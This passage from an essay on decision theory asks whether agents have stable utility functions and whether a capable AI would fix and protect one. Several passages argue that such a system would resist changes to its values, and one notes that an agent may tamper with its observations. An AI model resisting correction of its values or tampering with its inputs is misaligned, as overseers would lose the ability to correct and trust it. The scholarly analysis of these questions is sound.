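|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
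| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |

An observer who recorded only the hours would think that the listener's taste for music had grown. (In Stigler and Becker's full model, people also listen more when they are young because they expect to benefit from the skill later.)

Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria a person gets from each dose and so makes euphoria more expensive. Suppose someone has 10 units of money and their utility is always $-1/M - 1/Z$, where $M$ is euphoria and $Z$ is money left for other things. If a unit of money buys 1 unit of euphoria, they spend 5 on heroin. If it buys only 1/9 of a unit, they spend 7.5, and their euphoria falls from 5 to about 0.8. They spend more because they will give up a lot of other things to limit the loss of euphoria. Stigler and Becker infer that a higher price would have relatively little effect on how much heroin addicts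 use.

Nobody observes appreciation or euphoria directly, so we can fit almost any behaviour if we choose these hidden goods, and the way skill builds up, after seeing what people do. Bradley objects that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. The music model is less ad hoc if we can measure skill separately, for instance by testing how well people recognise a returning melody. It then predicts that listening won't increase in people whose skill hasn't improved, other things being equal.

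If preferences are states of the brain, a drug that alters the brain could easily alter preferences, and so could growing up. A model in which heroin affects only the cost of euphoria needs an explanation of why the drug leaves preferences alone, and Stigler and Becker don't give one.

These objections don't rule out explaining a particular change with a stable utility function, and the music model may well be right about some listeners. But it is harder to apply to the dinner guest. We could say the guest has become more skilled at producing compassion, but then compassion for animals must have been in their utility function before they showed any sign of it.

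### The boy whose interests will change

In a forum discussion about whether people have stable utility functions, one commenter gives the example of a nine-year-old boy who doesn't care whether the girls around him like him, but probably will in about five years. The commenter says we should define his utility function to include both his present preferences and the process that will change them, rather than conclude that the function itself will change.

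To test this, suppose the boy can choose now between a football match and a dance for his fourteenth birthday. If he chooses the dance because he expects to enjoy it by then, one function on dated outcomes may fit his choices at both ages. But if he chooses football now and would choose the dance at fourteen, no such function fits both choices, because they are between the same two events on the same date. As with the agent that ordered lunch from home, utility would also have to depend on when he chooses.

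The commenter's definition avoids this problem by including the whole process of change. But to predict the boy's choices with it, we would need to know how he will develop, and once we know that, calling the process part of his utility function adds nothing. If a cosmic ray strikes a child's brain and changes whom he is later attracted to, the commenter is willing to count even the ray's distant origin as part of the function. On this definition, no choice could show that the boy's utility function had changed.

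The same commenter argues that a utility function can't change because any function that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is static. However, the axioms apply to one set of preferences and don't require those preferences to stay the same over time. The boy could satisfy them with one function at nine and another at fourteen.

In a separate discussion, the blogger Nostalgebraist takes the opposite view, arguing that human behaviour doesn't come from any top-level preference function, even one that changes over time. His examples include someone who becomes a vegetarian out of a concern for animals that they really didn't have before, and a mathematician whose life's passion is a subject they hadn't always known existed. People often allow or welcome such changes, and some have children partly because they expect parenthood to give them new values. Nostalgebraist adds that people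 seek power less than a clever maximiser would.

This may be true of what happens inside people, but a utility function could still fit their choices. The evidence about power isn't decisive either, since a person's utility function could assign a low value to having power or to the work of getting it. Nostalgebraist also doubts that decision theory would predict people's behaviour accurately over a lifetime, which is the part of his view that can be tested by observing their choices.

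A participant in that discussion replies that people do have some stable goals, such as staying fed, warm and safe. Another points out that some people starve themselves or become martyrs for a cause. These cases show that something else can outweigh such goals, but the weight of the goals themselves could still be constant.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues on biological grounds that no single utility function could calculate the overall value of an outcome, a conclusion like Nostalgebraist's. The mechanisms by which organisms tell good from bad evolved at different times and respond to different aspects of a situation in different contexts. Their dependence on context is a better reason for the conclusion than their varied origins, if it makes an organism rank the same two outcomes differently in different situations. Varied origins don't establish the conclusion, because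 an agent can add up scores from very different sources.

### Reinforcement

In shard theory, rewards strengthen whichever influences led to them, so similar agents can end up with different values. Suppose two agents start with equal weights on music and sport, and each tosses a coin to decide how to spend the first evening. One gets music and the other sport. Each enjoys its evening, which multiplies its weight on that activity by 1.1. From then on, each agent always prefers the activity it tried first.

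At the start, both agents were indifferent between spending the tenth evening on music and spending it on sport. By that evening each has a preference, though they may have learned nothing about music or sport that would justify the change.

Stigler and Becker could explain the same behaviour by saying that each agent became skilled at what it did first. To test this, we could offer the first agent a style of music in which its earlier listening is no help. The agent should be keener on the new style than it would have been at the start if reinforcement has raised its weight on music in general, but not if it has only gained skill.

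### Refining a coarse value

An agent may also discover that something it valued as a whole has parts it values differently. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. Each thinks sharing it is no better than fighting for all of it. After reflection, they realise the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that is better for both.

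London and Mohseni use a version of decision theory, due to Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which acts and outcomes are all propositions. This lets an agent split an act $A$, such as sharing the orange, into two more specific acts. Before reflecting, the agent doesn't know what utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ it will give them, or what probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. London and Mohseni assume that its present utility for $A$ equals the utility it expects $A$ to have after reflection:

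$$U_0(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2}{p_1 + p_2}\right].$$

They call this the refinement reflection principle. They also assume the agent is uncertain enough about the results that the probability of $u_1$ equaling $u_2$ is zero.

Their main theorem says that if $A$ is one of the agent's best options, refining it has a positive expected value when reflection is free. If $V_0$ is the utility of the best option before refinement and $V'_0$ is that of the best option other than $A$, then

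$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{V'_0, u_1, u_2\}\big] > V_0.$$

In the proof, the agent gets a weighted average of $u_1$ and $u_2$ by choosing $A$ before refinement. Afterwards, it can choose the better of the two, which is worth more than the average unless $u_1$ and $u_2$ are equal.

For example, suppose the baker values both sharing and fighting at 5. She expects reflection to show that one part of the orange is worth 8 to her and the other 2, but she doesn't yet know which. If they share without discussing it, she thinks she is equally likely to get either part. After reflection, she can ask for the part worth 8, though knowing her preference may not help if someone else decides which part she gets.

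Reflection usually takes time and effort, so London and Mohseni also consider subtracting a fixed amount from the gain of each refinement. If each refinement is expected to bring a smaller gain than the last, the agent should stop when the next expected gain is smaller than that amount. With expected gains of 3, 1 and 0.4 and a fixed amount of 0.5, it should refine twice.

Refinement can sometimes settle a conflict between values without giving them weights. Suppose someone has bad news for a friend:

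| | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 2 | 6 |
| Tell the friend | 8 | 3.5 |
| Tell the friend bluntly | 8 | 0 |
| Tell the friend gently | 8 | 7 |

In the first two rows, telling the friend is more honest but silence is kinder. Splitting the second option into the last two adds the option of telling the friend gently, which is at least as good as every alternative on both values. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive chance of revealing such an option if the agent's uncertainty allows for one, but it might reveal only more options with the same conflict.

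The effect of refinement on a utility function depends on what the agent finds. If the baker finds that the parts are worth 8 and 2, sharing at random is still worth 5, and her new function only adds detail to the old one. If she finds that they are worth 9 and 5, sharing at random is now worth 7, so her utility for the original option has changed. The reflection principle allows this change, but not one whose direction she could have predicted.

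The nine-year-old boy's change is different because he can predict its direction. London and Mohseni say their results concern commitments that an agent already endorses and makes more precise, not experiences that transform the agent. The theorem also assumes the new utilities are the right ones. Someone who expects a cult recruiter to change their values would reject the reflection principle in that case, and the theorem would give them no reason to attend the meeting.

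### When the old terms no longer apply

A utility function may also stop working when the agent adopts a new model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that believes in classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic or clearly defined objects, its utility function can't evaluate states of the new model, because it is defined only on states of the old one.

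The dinner guest test doesn't work here. We can't ask the agent to rank the same fully described outcomes before and after the change, because the old descriptions use terms its new model lacks. New information started the change, but the old utility function doesn't determine what the agent should now want.

De Blanc proposes translating the old utility function to the new states. Let $U$ be the utility function on the old states, and let $\phi$ map each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. The agent can then give each new state the expected value of $U$ under that distribution. He chooses $\phi$, together with a map in the other direction, so that the two models simulate each other as closely as possible, both in what each action will do and in what the agent will observe.

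He tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end, but then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search found this translation:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
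| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end still has a utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, as expected. If the agent had instead wanted to be in the third cell from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth cell and only about 0.5 to the new third cell. That is right if the agent meant "next to the right end" and wrong if it meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old model, so we can't tell from that model's structure which one the agent meant.

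De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and the calculations become impractical for large ones. He also considers defining utility over the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. He rejects this because we usually care about the world itself, and an agent that cares only about its observations may tamper with whatever produces them.

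If a designer fixes the translation to every possible model before switching the agent on, the agent has a complete utility function from the start, and discovering the fifth cell only changes its beliefs. If the agent has to invent a translation later, its old utility function doesn't determine the new one. Some of an agent's values may translate easily while others don't. For example, someone who loses their faith can still value kindness, but may find nothing in their new view of the world that corresponds to serving God.

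### Choosing for a changed self

An agent that expects its values to change has to decide which values to use when it makes a choice. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities that the agent's past, present and future selves would give to each option, then using the agent's present beliefs to calculate expected values.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move from a village to a city. She dreamed of the city as a child but now prefers the village. Whichever she chooses, she expects to grow to like it:

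| | Past self (weight 0.1) | Present self (weight 0.4) | Future self (weight 0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the city | 8 | 4 | 9 | 0.8 + 1.6 + 4.5 = 6.9 |
| Stay in the village | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0.3 + 2.4 + 3.5 = 6.2 |

She should move, although her present self would rather stay. The two numbers for her future self belong to different possible people, the one she will become if she moves and the one she will become if she stays.

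The main objection is that the selves' utilities may have no common unit. Halving all the utilities of the future self who moved to the city wouldn't change that self's choices, but it would lower the city's average to 4.65, so the woman should stay in the village. Comparing safety with pleasure raises the same difficulty, except that here the present self can't observe the future self's choices.

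One reply is to find something that matters equally to every self, such as avoiding a day of toothache, and use it as the unit. But this assumes that at least one value stays constant, and someone who expects to become much tougher might doubt that even avoiding a toothache will matter as much to them later.

The weights are also open to dispute. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the city averages 5.9 and the village 6.0, so she should stay. If her future selves have a lot of weight, she may have a reason to take a drug that would make her delighted with whatever happens. She could give less weight to future selves whose values she now rejects, but then the choice would depend largely on her present values.

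Even if she settles on the weights, the average may not remain stable. If she always gives her present self a weight of 0.4, that weight moves to a different self as she gets older, and she may regret or reverse her earlier choices. To avoid this, she would have to fix the weight for each age, so that at fifty she still gives her values at thirty the weight she gave them then.

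## Would a system with many values give itself one fixed utility function?

The woman choosing between the village and the city may keep changing her mind for the rest of her life. Some writers on AI expect a very capable system to stop such changes in itself, and their argument has three steps. First, a system whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes lose by its own standards. Second, a capable system will notice these losses and change itself to prevent them. Third, once its choices fit one utility function, it will protect that function from further change.

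### Paying to go in a circle

The simplest example of such a loss is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. Take the agent that compares options by a majority of its values (safety, pleasure and cheapness). It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it has C, and a trader charges a penny for each swap, too little to change how the options rank on cheapness. The agent pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It ends up with C again and three fewer pennies.

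An agent with circular preferences can lose even when no trader exploits it. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, gives the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time taking taxis from city to city.

An agent can also lose by trading its values against each other at different rates. Suppose a hospital administrator cares about both children and elderly patients. He moves money within one department so that 2 more children survive but 8 more elderly patients die. In another department, he moves money so that 4 more elderly patients survive but 2 more children die. Overall, the same number of children survive and 4 more elderly patients die. If he had used the same exchange rate in both departments, he would have rejected at least one of these changes.

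*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* also describes a money pump for the people in Allais's experiment. A coin toss will decide whether they get nothing or a prize. A switch determines whether the prize is the certain million or the 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts on the certain million. Before the toss, they choose between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. They prefer the second, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If they win the toss, they prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back.

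These examples don't prove that every agent without a utility function can lose in this way. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents them as intuitive reasons to expect a theorem, and refers readers to harder results for the real argument. It also says that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But it adds that a system much more intelligent than people could still look consistent to them, because they might not be able to spot its remaining mistakes.

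### From losses to a fixed function

Nostalgebraist doubts that human behaviour comes from any top-level preference function, and asks why a system would come to have a fixed goal. One reply compares an agent with changing goals to a group of agents fighting over resources. It gives the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf every full moon and then wants different things. Human Alice might chain up the werewolf or look for a cure. The two selves could also agree to become a single agent that maximises a compromise between their utility functions.

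To see why both might agree, suppose human Alice always wants a switch on, the werewolf always wants it off, and Alice spends half her time in each form. After each change, she spends an hour getting to the switch and flipping it, so it is on half the time. If the two selves instead toss a coin once to set the switch and then leave it alone, each still has an even chance of getting what it wants at any moment, and neither wastes any more hours. Both selves prefer a stable arrangement, although they disagree about which one would be best.

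The third step relies on an argument about self-preservation. If someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he will refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die. Similarly, an agent with a utility function judges any proposed change to that function by the function it has now. If it expects to pursue different outcomes after the change, it will usually expect those outcomes to be worse.

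### Which theorems assume complete preferences?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first step. In 2023 he argued that no theorem establishes it. The argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley goes through the theorems that people cite:

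| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and Savage's | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms have an expected utility representation | Whether an agent that violates the axioms loses anything |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | What the agent's preferences must be like |
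| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | What the agent's preferences must be like |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | Whether the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone gives a coin a 0.6 probability of landing heads and a 0.7 probability of landing tails. We offer them 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and lose 0.2 apples whatever happens. Avoiding such losses is a good reason to have consistent probabilities, but it doesn't show that they must be able to rank apples against oranges.

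Some critics think Thornley is quibbling about words. They use "coherence theorem" for any result that derives consistency from a principle about not harming oneself, and several results meet that description. Thornley replies that people can use the term as they like, but that the argument for expected utility still needs the stronger claim.

That leaves completeness as the main gap. According to Thornley, even Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume the agent's preferences are complete.

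### Refusing to end up worse off

An agent with several values may have incomplete preferences because it has no precise weights. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, notes that preferences can be incomplete when someone finds several utility functions reasonable and the functions conflict. Thornley gives an example in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. Someone is choosing a career and cares about love and money. They think the weight on love should be between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest on money:

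| | Love | Money | Total with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Better-paid accountant | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The person prefers one career to another only if it scores at least as high on both totals and higher on one. They prefer the better-paid accounting job to the worse-paid one, but have no preference between being a musician and either accounting job.

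This person can end up with a worse job than they started with, without making any swap that goes against their preferences. They might give up the better-paid accounting job to become a musician, then give up music for the worse-paid accounting job.

However, their preferences don't force them to make these swaps. Thornley suggests never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who gave up the better-paid accounting job would then refuse the worse-paid one and remain a musician.

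Thornley also argues that following the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its options and choices. Suppose an agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. At least one of these isn't worse than A, because otherwise the agent would have foreseen the result and taken A. So if the rule forbids B because B is worse than A, C isn't worse than A. The agent then can't prefer B to C, because transitivity would make C worse than A too.

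One reply is that an agent following this rule will look to an observer as if it had complete preferences. An observer who sees the person give up the better-paid accounting job for music, then refuse the worse-paid accounting job, can assign equal utility to music and the better-paid job and lower utility to the worse-paid one.

But other choices that the rule permits don't fit any utility function on careers. Suppose the person swaps the worse-paid accounting job for music and then swaps back, without knowing what the next offer will be. A utility function that fits both swaps must give the two careers equal utility. The person is then offered a slightly better music job, which they prefer to the original one, but they refuse it and stay in accounting. The function would have to rank the new job above accounting, so someone maximizing it would accept.

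Another objection is that the rule can leave an agent worse off after bad luck. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed £5 for a 50% chance of £20, and wins nothing. If someone then offers it £4, the rule forbids it to accept, because £4 is worse than the £5 it turned down, even though refusing leaves it with nothing. So when outcomes are uncertain, the rule has to apply to plans made in advance, not to how they turn out.

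Some critics accept that preferences can be incomplete, but think the gaps will be unimportant. An extremely powerful system might maximise expected utility in every case except one that never comes up. The theorems would technically not apply to it, but one could still use a utility function to predict everything it does. Whether gaps matter therefore depends on what they concern. A gap about the timing of shutdown, for example, could matter a great deal. Thornley wants to build systems with no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they won't give up anything to influence the timing.

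### A contract between values

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to complete them. Wentworth had argued the opposite four years earlier. In their example, David and John share a pizza. David's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. John therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

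Suppose the pair will start with mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy otherwise. Someone will offer them anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. With both vetoes, they never trade. They could agree in advance to give up both vetoes, but David would be worse off, because the pair would usually trade away anchovy, his favourite of the three.

The solution is to make David's concession random. John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a probability of 1/3:

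| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| David gives his up a third of the time | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Under the randomised contract, the chance of anchovy stays at 75%, and all the chance of mushroom moves to pepperoni. Both David and John gain 0.25. If David gives up his veto, the pair's preferences become complete, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, we can give anchovy and pepperoni equal utility, with mushroom below them. Either way, a utility function fits the pair's later choices.

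Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make such contracts until a utility function represents their choices. They call this an intuitive argument that still needs rigorous treatment, and they list several problems. David and John might disagree about which offers will come, so they might not find probabilities that suit them both. The two might also accept a pizza they dislike because they hope to trade it for a better one. A pizza's value would then depend on the time left and on what they learn, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

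The argument also applies to markets. Most economists think no single utility function represents most real markets. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, someone could profit by arranging the missing contracts. One commenter replies that contracts are expensive, and that bargaining can fail even between rational people when they have private information. Private information may matter less within one agent, if its parts can inspect each other's values.

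### Planning ahead without a contract

Thornley accepts that David and John lose when they veto one trade at a time, but thinks they can avoid the loss by planning. Under his proposed Caprice Rule, an agent rejects any plan if another available plan is at least as good according to all of its utility functions and better according to at least one. The agent may choose any of the remaining plans. Before they know which pizza they will start with, David and John would reject the plan of never trading, because the plan in the contract is better for both. They can do this without completing their preferences.

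Wentworth replies that agents usually don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answers that an agent can treat uncertain offers as lotteries. Suppose someone can become an accountant now, or become a musician with an even chance of later being offered a swap to the better-paid accounting job. If they would accept, starting as a musician has expected scores of 5 for love and 5.5 for money. Its totals are 5.3 and 5.2, compared with 6 and 4 for accounting. Neither choice is better on both totals, so the rule allows either.

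Another commenter finds this unsatisfactory. The person who chooses music will end up either in a better-paid version of the accounting job or in a career they don't consider worse than accounting, so perhaps they should always prefer music.

Thornley shows that this reasoning leads in a circle. Suppose a coin toss determines the results of two gambles:

| Option | Result if heads | Result if tails |
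|---|---|---|
| Musician | Musician | Musician |
| First gamble | Slightly worse job as a musician | Slightly better job as an accountant |
| Accountant | Accountant | Accountant |
| Second gamble | Slightly worse job as an accountant | Slightly better job as a musician |

For each option and the one below it, one side of the coin gives a better result under the upper option, and the person has no preference between the two results on the other side. By the commenter's reasoning, the person should therefore prefer each option to the one below it. But the same reasoning also implies that they should prefer the second gamble to being a musician, so an agent that used it to avoid one kind of money pump would expose itself to another.

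These replies make it doubtful that an agent with incomplete preferences must change itself to avoid losses. The agent has a reason to change its preferences only if it can foresee a loss, and in that case it can plan around the loss instead. But a designer or training process could select agents that lose less often. Thornley accepts that such selection might complete an agent's preferences, at least if that is easier than teaching the agent to plan.

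He also acknowledges that an agent may have no reason to keep its gaps. Replacing a gap with a preference only makes the agent choose something it was already willing to choose. So the agent might not resist making its preferences complete, even though nothing forces it to complete them.

### How much completion does planning cause?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) makes the case for planning more precise through a set of proofs. Under its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks one that wasn't previously worse than any other such plan. The agent uses the past only to break ties, so it never has to choose something it likes less. The proofs show that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when choosing under uncertainty. They hold even if the agent's preferences aren't transitive, as long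 as no cycle contains a strict preference.

The remaining worry is that each choice settles another comparison, and the agent eventually behaves as if its preferences were complete. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, and they are in opposite directions. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that this is harmless, because the mule could have chosen either direction at the start.

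The argument is harder to apply when the agent meets options it had never considered. The proofs for this case concern decisions without chance events. If no new options appear, the agent completes none of its preferences. If new ones appear, the number of options it can't compare with each other limits how far it can complete its preferences, however many choices it makes.

One critic replies that under the rule *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes, completion still happens, but all at the first step. The two sides are describing different things. Once the mule has chosen a plan, one utility function can fit what it does from then on. But if we put the same mule in the same place many times, it may sometimes go to the hay and sometimes to the water, and no utility function that ranks one above the other will predict all of its choices.

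The philosopher Adam Bales rejects the argument for expected utility more broadly. In a summary of his paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Harris lists three claims that Bales thinks are false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it. Bales recommends using several models of advanced AI and paying more attention to what goals it is likely to develop. That seems sensible, since we learn little from knowing that a system has a utility function until we know what the function ranks highly.

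### Would the system want to be fixed?

Even if inconsistent values harm a system, removing the inconsistency could harm it more. One critic of the argument starts from shard theory, in which learned values influence decisions more strongly in some situations than in others. He expects training to produce systems with values like these, because nobody knows how to design a highly intelligent system by hand and give it a fixed goal. He would refuse a pill that turned him into a maximiser of one fixed utility function, because human values are complex and the pill would destroy most of them. He expects systems with similar values to refuse as well.

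Whether a system should refuse to fix its utility function depends on what it wants in other situations. The agent that prefers salad at home and a doughnut in the bakery has a reason to fix its weights. It settles for soup at the café only because it knows it would buy a doughnut in the bakery. If it could permanently fix the weights it has at home, it could go to the bakery and have the salad.

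But suppose another agent thinks, wherever it is, that doughnuts are right for bakeries and salads for home. One utility function on pairs of food and place already describes this agent. Replacing it with a function on foods alone would make the agent worse off by its own standards. The same applies to Alice's two selves if each wants the switch in a certain position only during its own time. They then have no conflict to settle, and flipping the switch may be worth the hour it takes.

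So the critic has a good argument against a pill that ignores the situation. His argument is weaker against a fixed function that takes the situation into account, since such a function could preserve everything the system cares about. It would settle only the cases where the system now works against itself.

Others expect such conflicts to disappear without a pill. One commenter imagines a mind in which some parts cooperate and the others get in each other's way. The parts that cooperate achieve more, so they gradually win over the rest. The critic replies that each part has more influence in some situations than in others, so parts that cooperate in one situation may be unable to do so in the next. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, expects a system to compile its values into one function. A system that plans would then at least not have to work out again in each new situation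 how its values trade off.

Another argument is that a system that can rewrite itself will keep changing until it reaches a stable form, one it has no reason to change, and a utility function is the best-known example of such a form. One defender says the argument is very much not a theorem, and mentions satisficers, agents that accept any option that is good enough, as a possible exception. A satisficer may have no reason to change itself if its present form is good enough, but it may also have no reason to refuse to become a maximiser.

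Consistent values also needn't be fixed. One participant in the discussion with Nostalgebraist thinks that a system's values will bargain until the system behaves as if it had a utility function. But he also expects the system to adopt new values when its existing ones give poor guidance. For example, someone whose values are "don't steal" and "be nice" may need a further principle to choose between charities. They might adopt utilitarianism, find that it sometimes requires stealing, and then use it only for questions their older values don't settle.

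### Are more intelligent agents more coherent?

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein used a survey to test whether more intelligent agents are already more coherent, as we might expect if capable systems tend to remove their inconsistencies. Experts judged the intelligence and coherence of various machine learning models, living things and organisations. The entities they judged more intelligent tended to be the ones they judged less coherent. They rated a single ant the most coherent and a human one of the least.

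One objection is that the experts may have judged how simple an entity's goals are rather than how coherent the entity is. An ant that looks after its queen seems to have one purpose, while a person seems to have hundreds. But an ant moved far from its nest might keep following the same routines without helping the queen. A person who moves to another country usually finds new ways to get food and make friends. If coherence means pursuing the same ends by whatever means are available, the person may be more coherent than the ant.

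Sohl-Dickstein also suggested more objective measures of coherence, but critics object that these measure different things. Machine learning models are measured by how well their behaviour holds up when the environment changes, animals by the share of their resources spent on survival and reproduction, and organisations by the share spent on their stated mission. A human would do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because people spend so much on other things. A person who spends money on music instead of children could still have a stable utility function that ranks music highly.

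The survey is therefore evidence against the idea that intelligence automatically produces simple goals. It is much weaker evidence about whether one utility function fits an agent's choices. Also, most of these entities could not rewrite their own values, as a very capable system would according to the argument.

### Remaining a coalition

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed coalitional agency as an alternative to a single fixed utility function. In his account, an agent remains a coalition of parts with their own goals. The coalition needs a way of making decisions that gives each part a reason to be honest about what it wants.

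We can see why honesty matters by supposing that the parts report their own scores:

| | Safety part's score | Pleasure part's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If both parts report their values accurately, the agent chooses Y. But the safety part can get X by reporting a value of 10 for X and 0 for Y. The pleasure part can exaggerate in the opposite direction, and the scores then no longer reflect the strength of either part's preference.

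One solution is to give each part a budget of influence, measured in the same units as the scores. When a part's report changes the decision, its budget shrinks by the amount the other part loses. If the safety part exaggerates to get X, it gains 2 but loses 3 from its budget, because the pleasure part's score falls from 6 to 3, so it does better by being honest. The pleasure part, whose report changes the decision from X to Y, gains 3 and loses 2 from its budget.

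The coalition's choices may now depend on its history. If the pleasure part has already used up its budget, it can't secure Y, so the coalition chooses X. No utility function on X and Y alone fits both choices. We could include the budgets in the function's domain, but the function would then mostly describe how the coalition makes decisions.

This kind of coalition makes sense only if the parts can act strategically. The commuter's safety score can't exaggerate, because it is a number in a table. Learned parts might exaggerate without intending to, if training strengthens whichever part's preferred option is chosen. Even then, the parts might prefer to merge into one function if they could verify each other's values and agree on the weights.

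### Where the disagreement lies

Thornley rejects the first step, the claim that an agent without a utility function must risk losing by its own standards, because an agent with incomplete preferences can plan to avoid such losses. Wentworth and Lorell think the agent will still do better by completing its preferences. The critic who refuses the pill rejects the second step, because he thinks a system would lose more by giving up its situation-dependent values than it would gain in consistency. Ngo's proposal also challenges the second step, since it offers a way for parts to cooperate without merging. Those who expect values to bargain and then admit new ones accept much of the second step but reject the third, the claim that the resulting function will stay fixed.

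## Do people's choices fit a stable utility function?

People hold many competing values. Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have offered people pairs of options and looked for cycles in their choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function on the options can fit a cycle.

One difficulty is that people often choose differently when they face the same pair again. There are three ways to describe someone like this:

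- One function plus noise: the person has a fixed ranking but sometimes makes mistakes.
- A mixture of functions: the person always follows some transitive ranking, but not always the same one.
- No function: the person's preferences form a cycle even when they make no mistakes.

To tell these apart, an experimenter has to offer the same choices many times, and the person's tastes may change in the meantime. In 1942 the economists Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman imagined offering a child the same combinations of candy and ice cream day after day. They expected the child's preferences to change before the experimenter had enough data.

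### Choosing a marriage partner

In one of the first experiments on cycles, 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used the results to argue that utility theory can't even approximate people's preferences in many economic situations. The decision theorist Fishburn gives the descriptions of the partners:

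| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| Y | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| Z | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

X is better than Y on two of the three attributes, Y is better than Z on two, and Z is better than X on two. Seventeen students, or 27%, chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, as they would if they always picked the option that was better on more attributes.

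The direction of the cycles is better evidence than their number that the attributes caused them. If all the students had tossed coins, about 15 or 16 of them would have produced a cycle, so the number isn't remarkable, but only half of those cycles would have gone in this direction.

A mixture of utility functions could also have produced these cyclic choices. Suppose each student picked one attribute at random for each choice and took the partner who was better on it. Each choice in the cycle would then have a probability of 2/3, and all three together 8/27, so we would expect about 18 students to show this cycle and about 2 to show the reverse. Since each student saw each pair only once, May's experiment can't distinguish random choice of an attribute from majority vote.

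In a more recent experiment, people chose repeatedly between potential partners for short-term and long-term relationships. *Transitive Mate Preferences* compares four models that require transitive preferences with four that don't, and finds that all four transitive models account for the choices better.

### Tversky's gambles

The most influential evidence for cycles comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, wanted to find out whether an experimenter could reliably produce cycles, not how common they are. He used five gambles:

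| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| b | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| c | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| d | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| e | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

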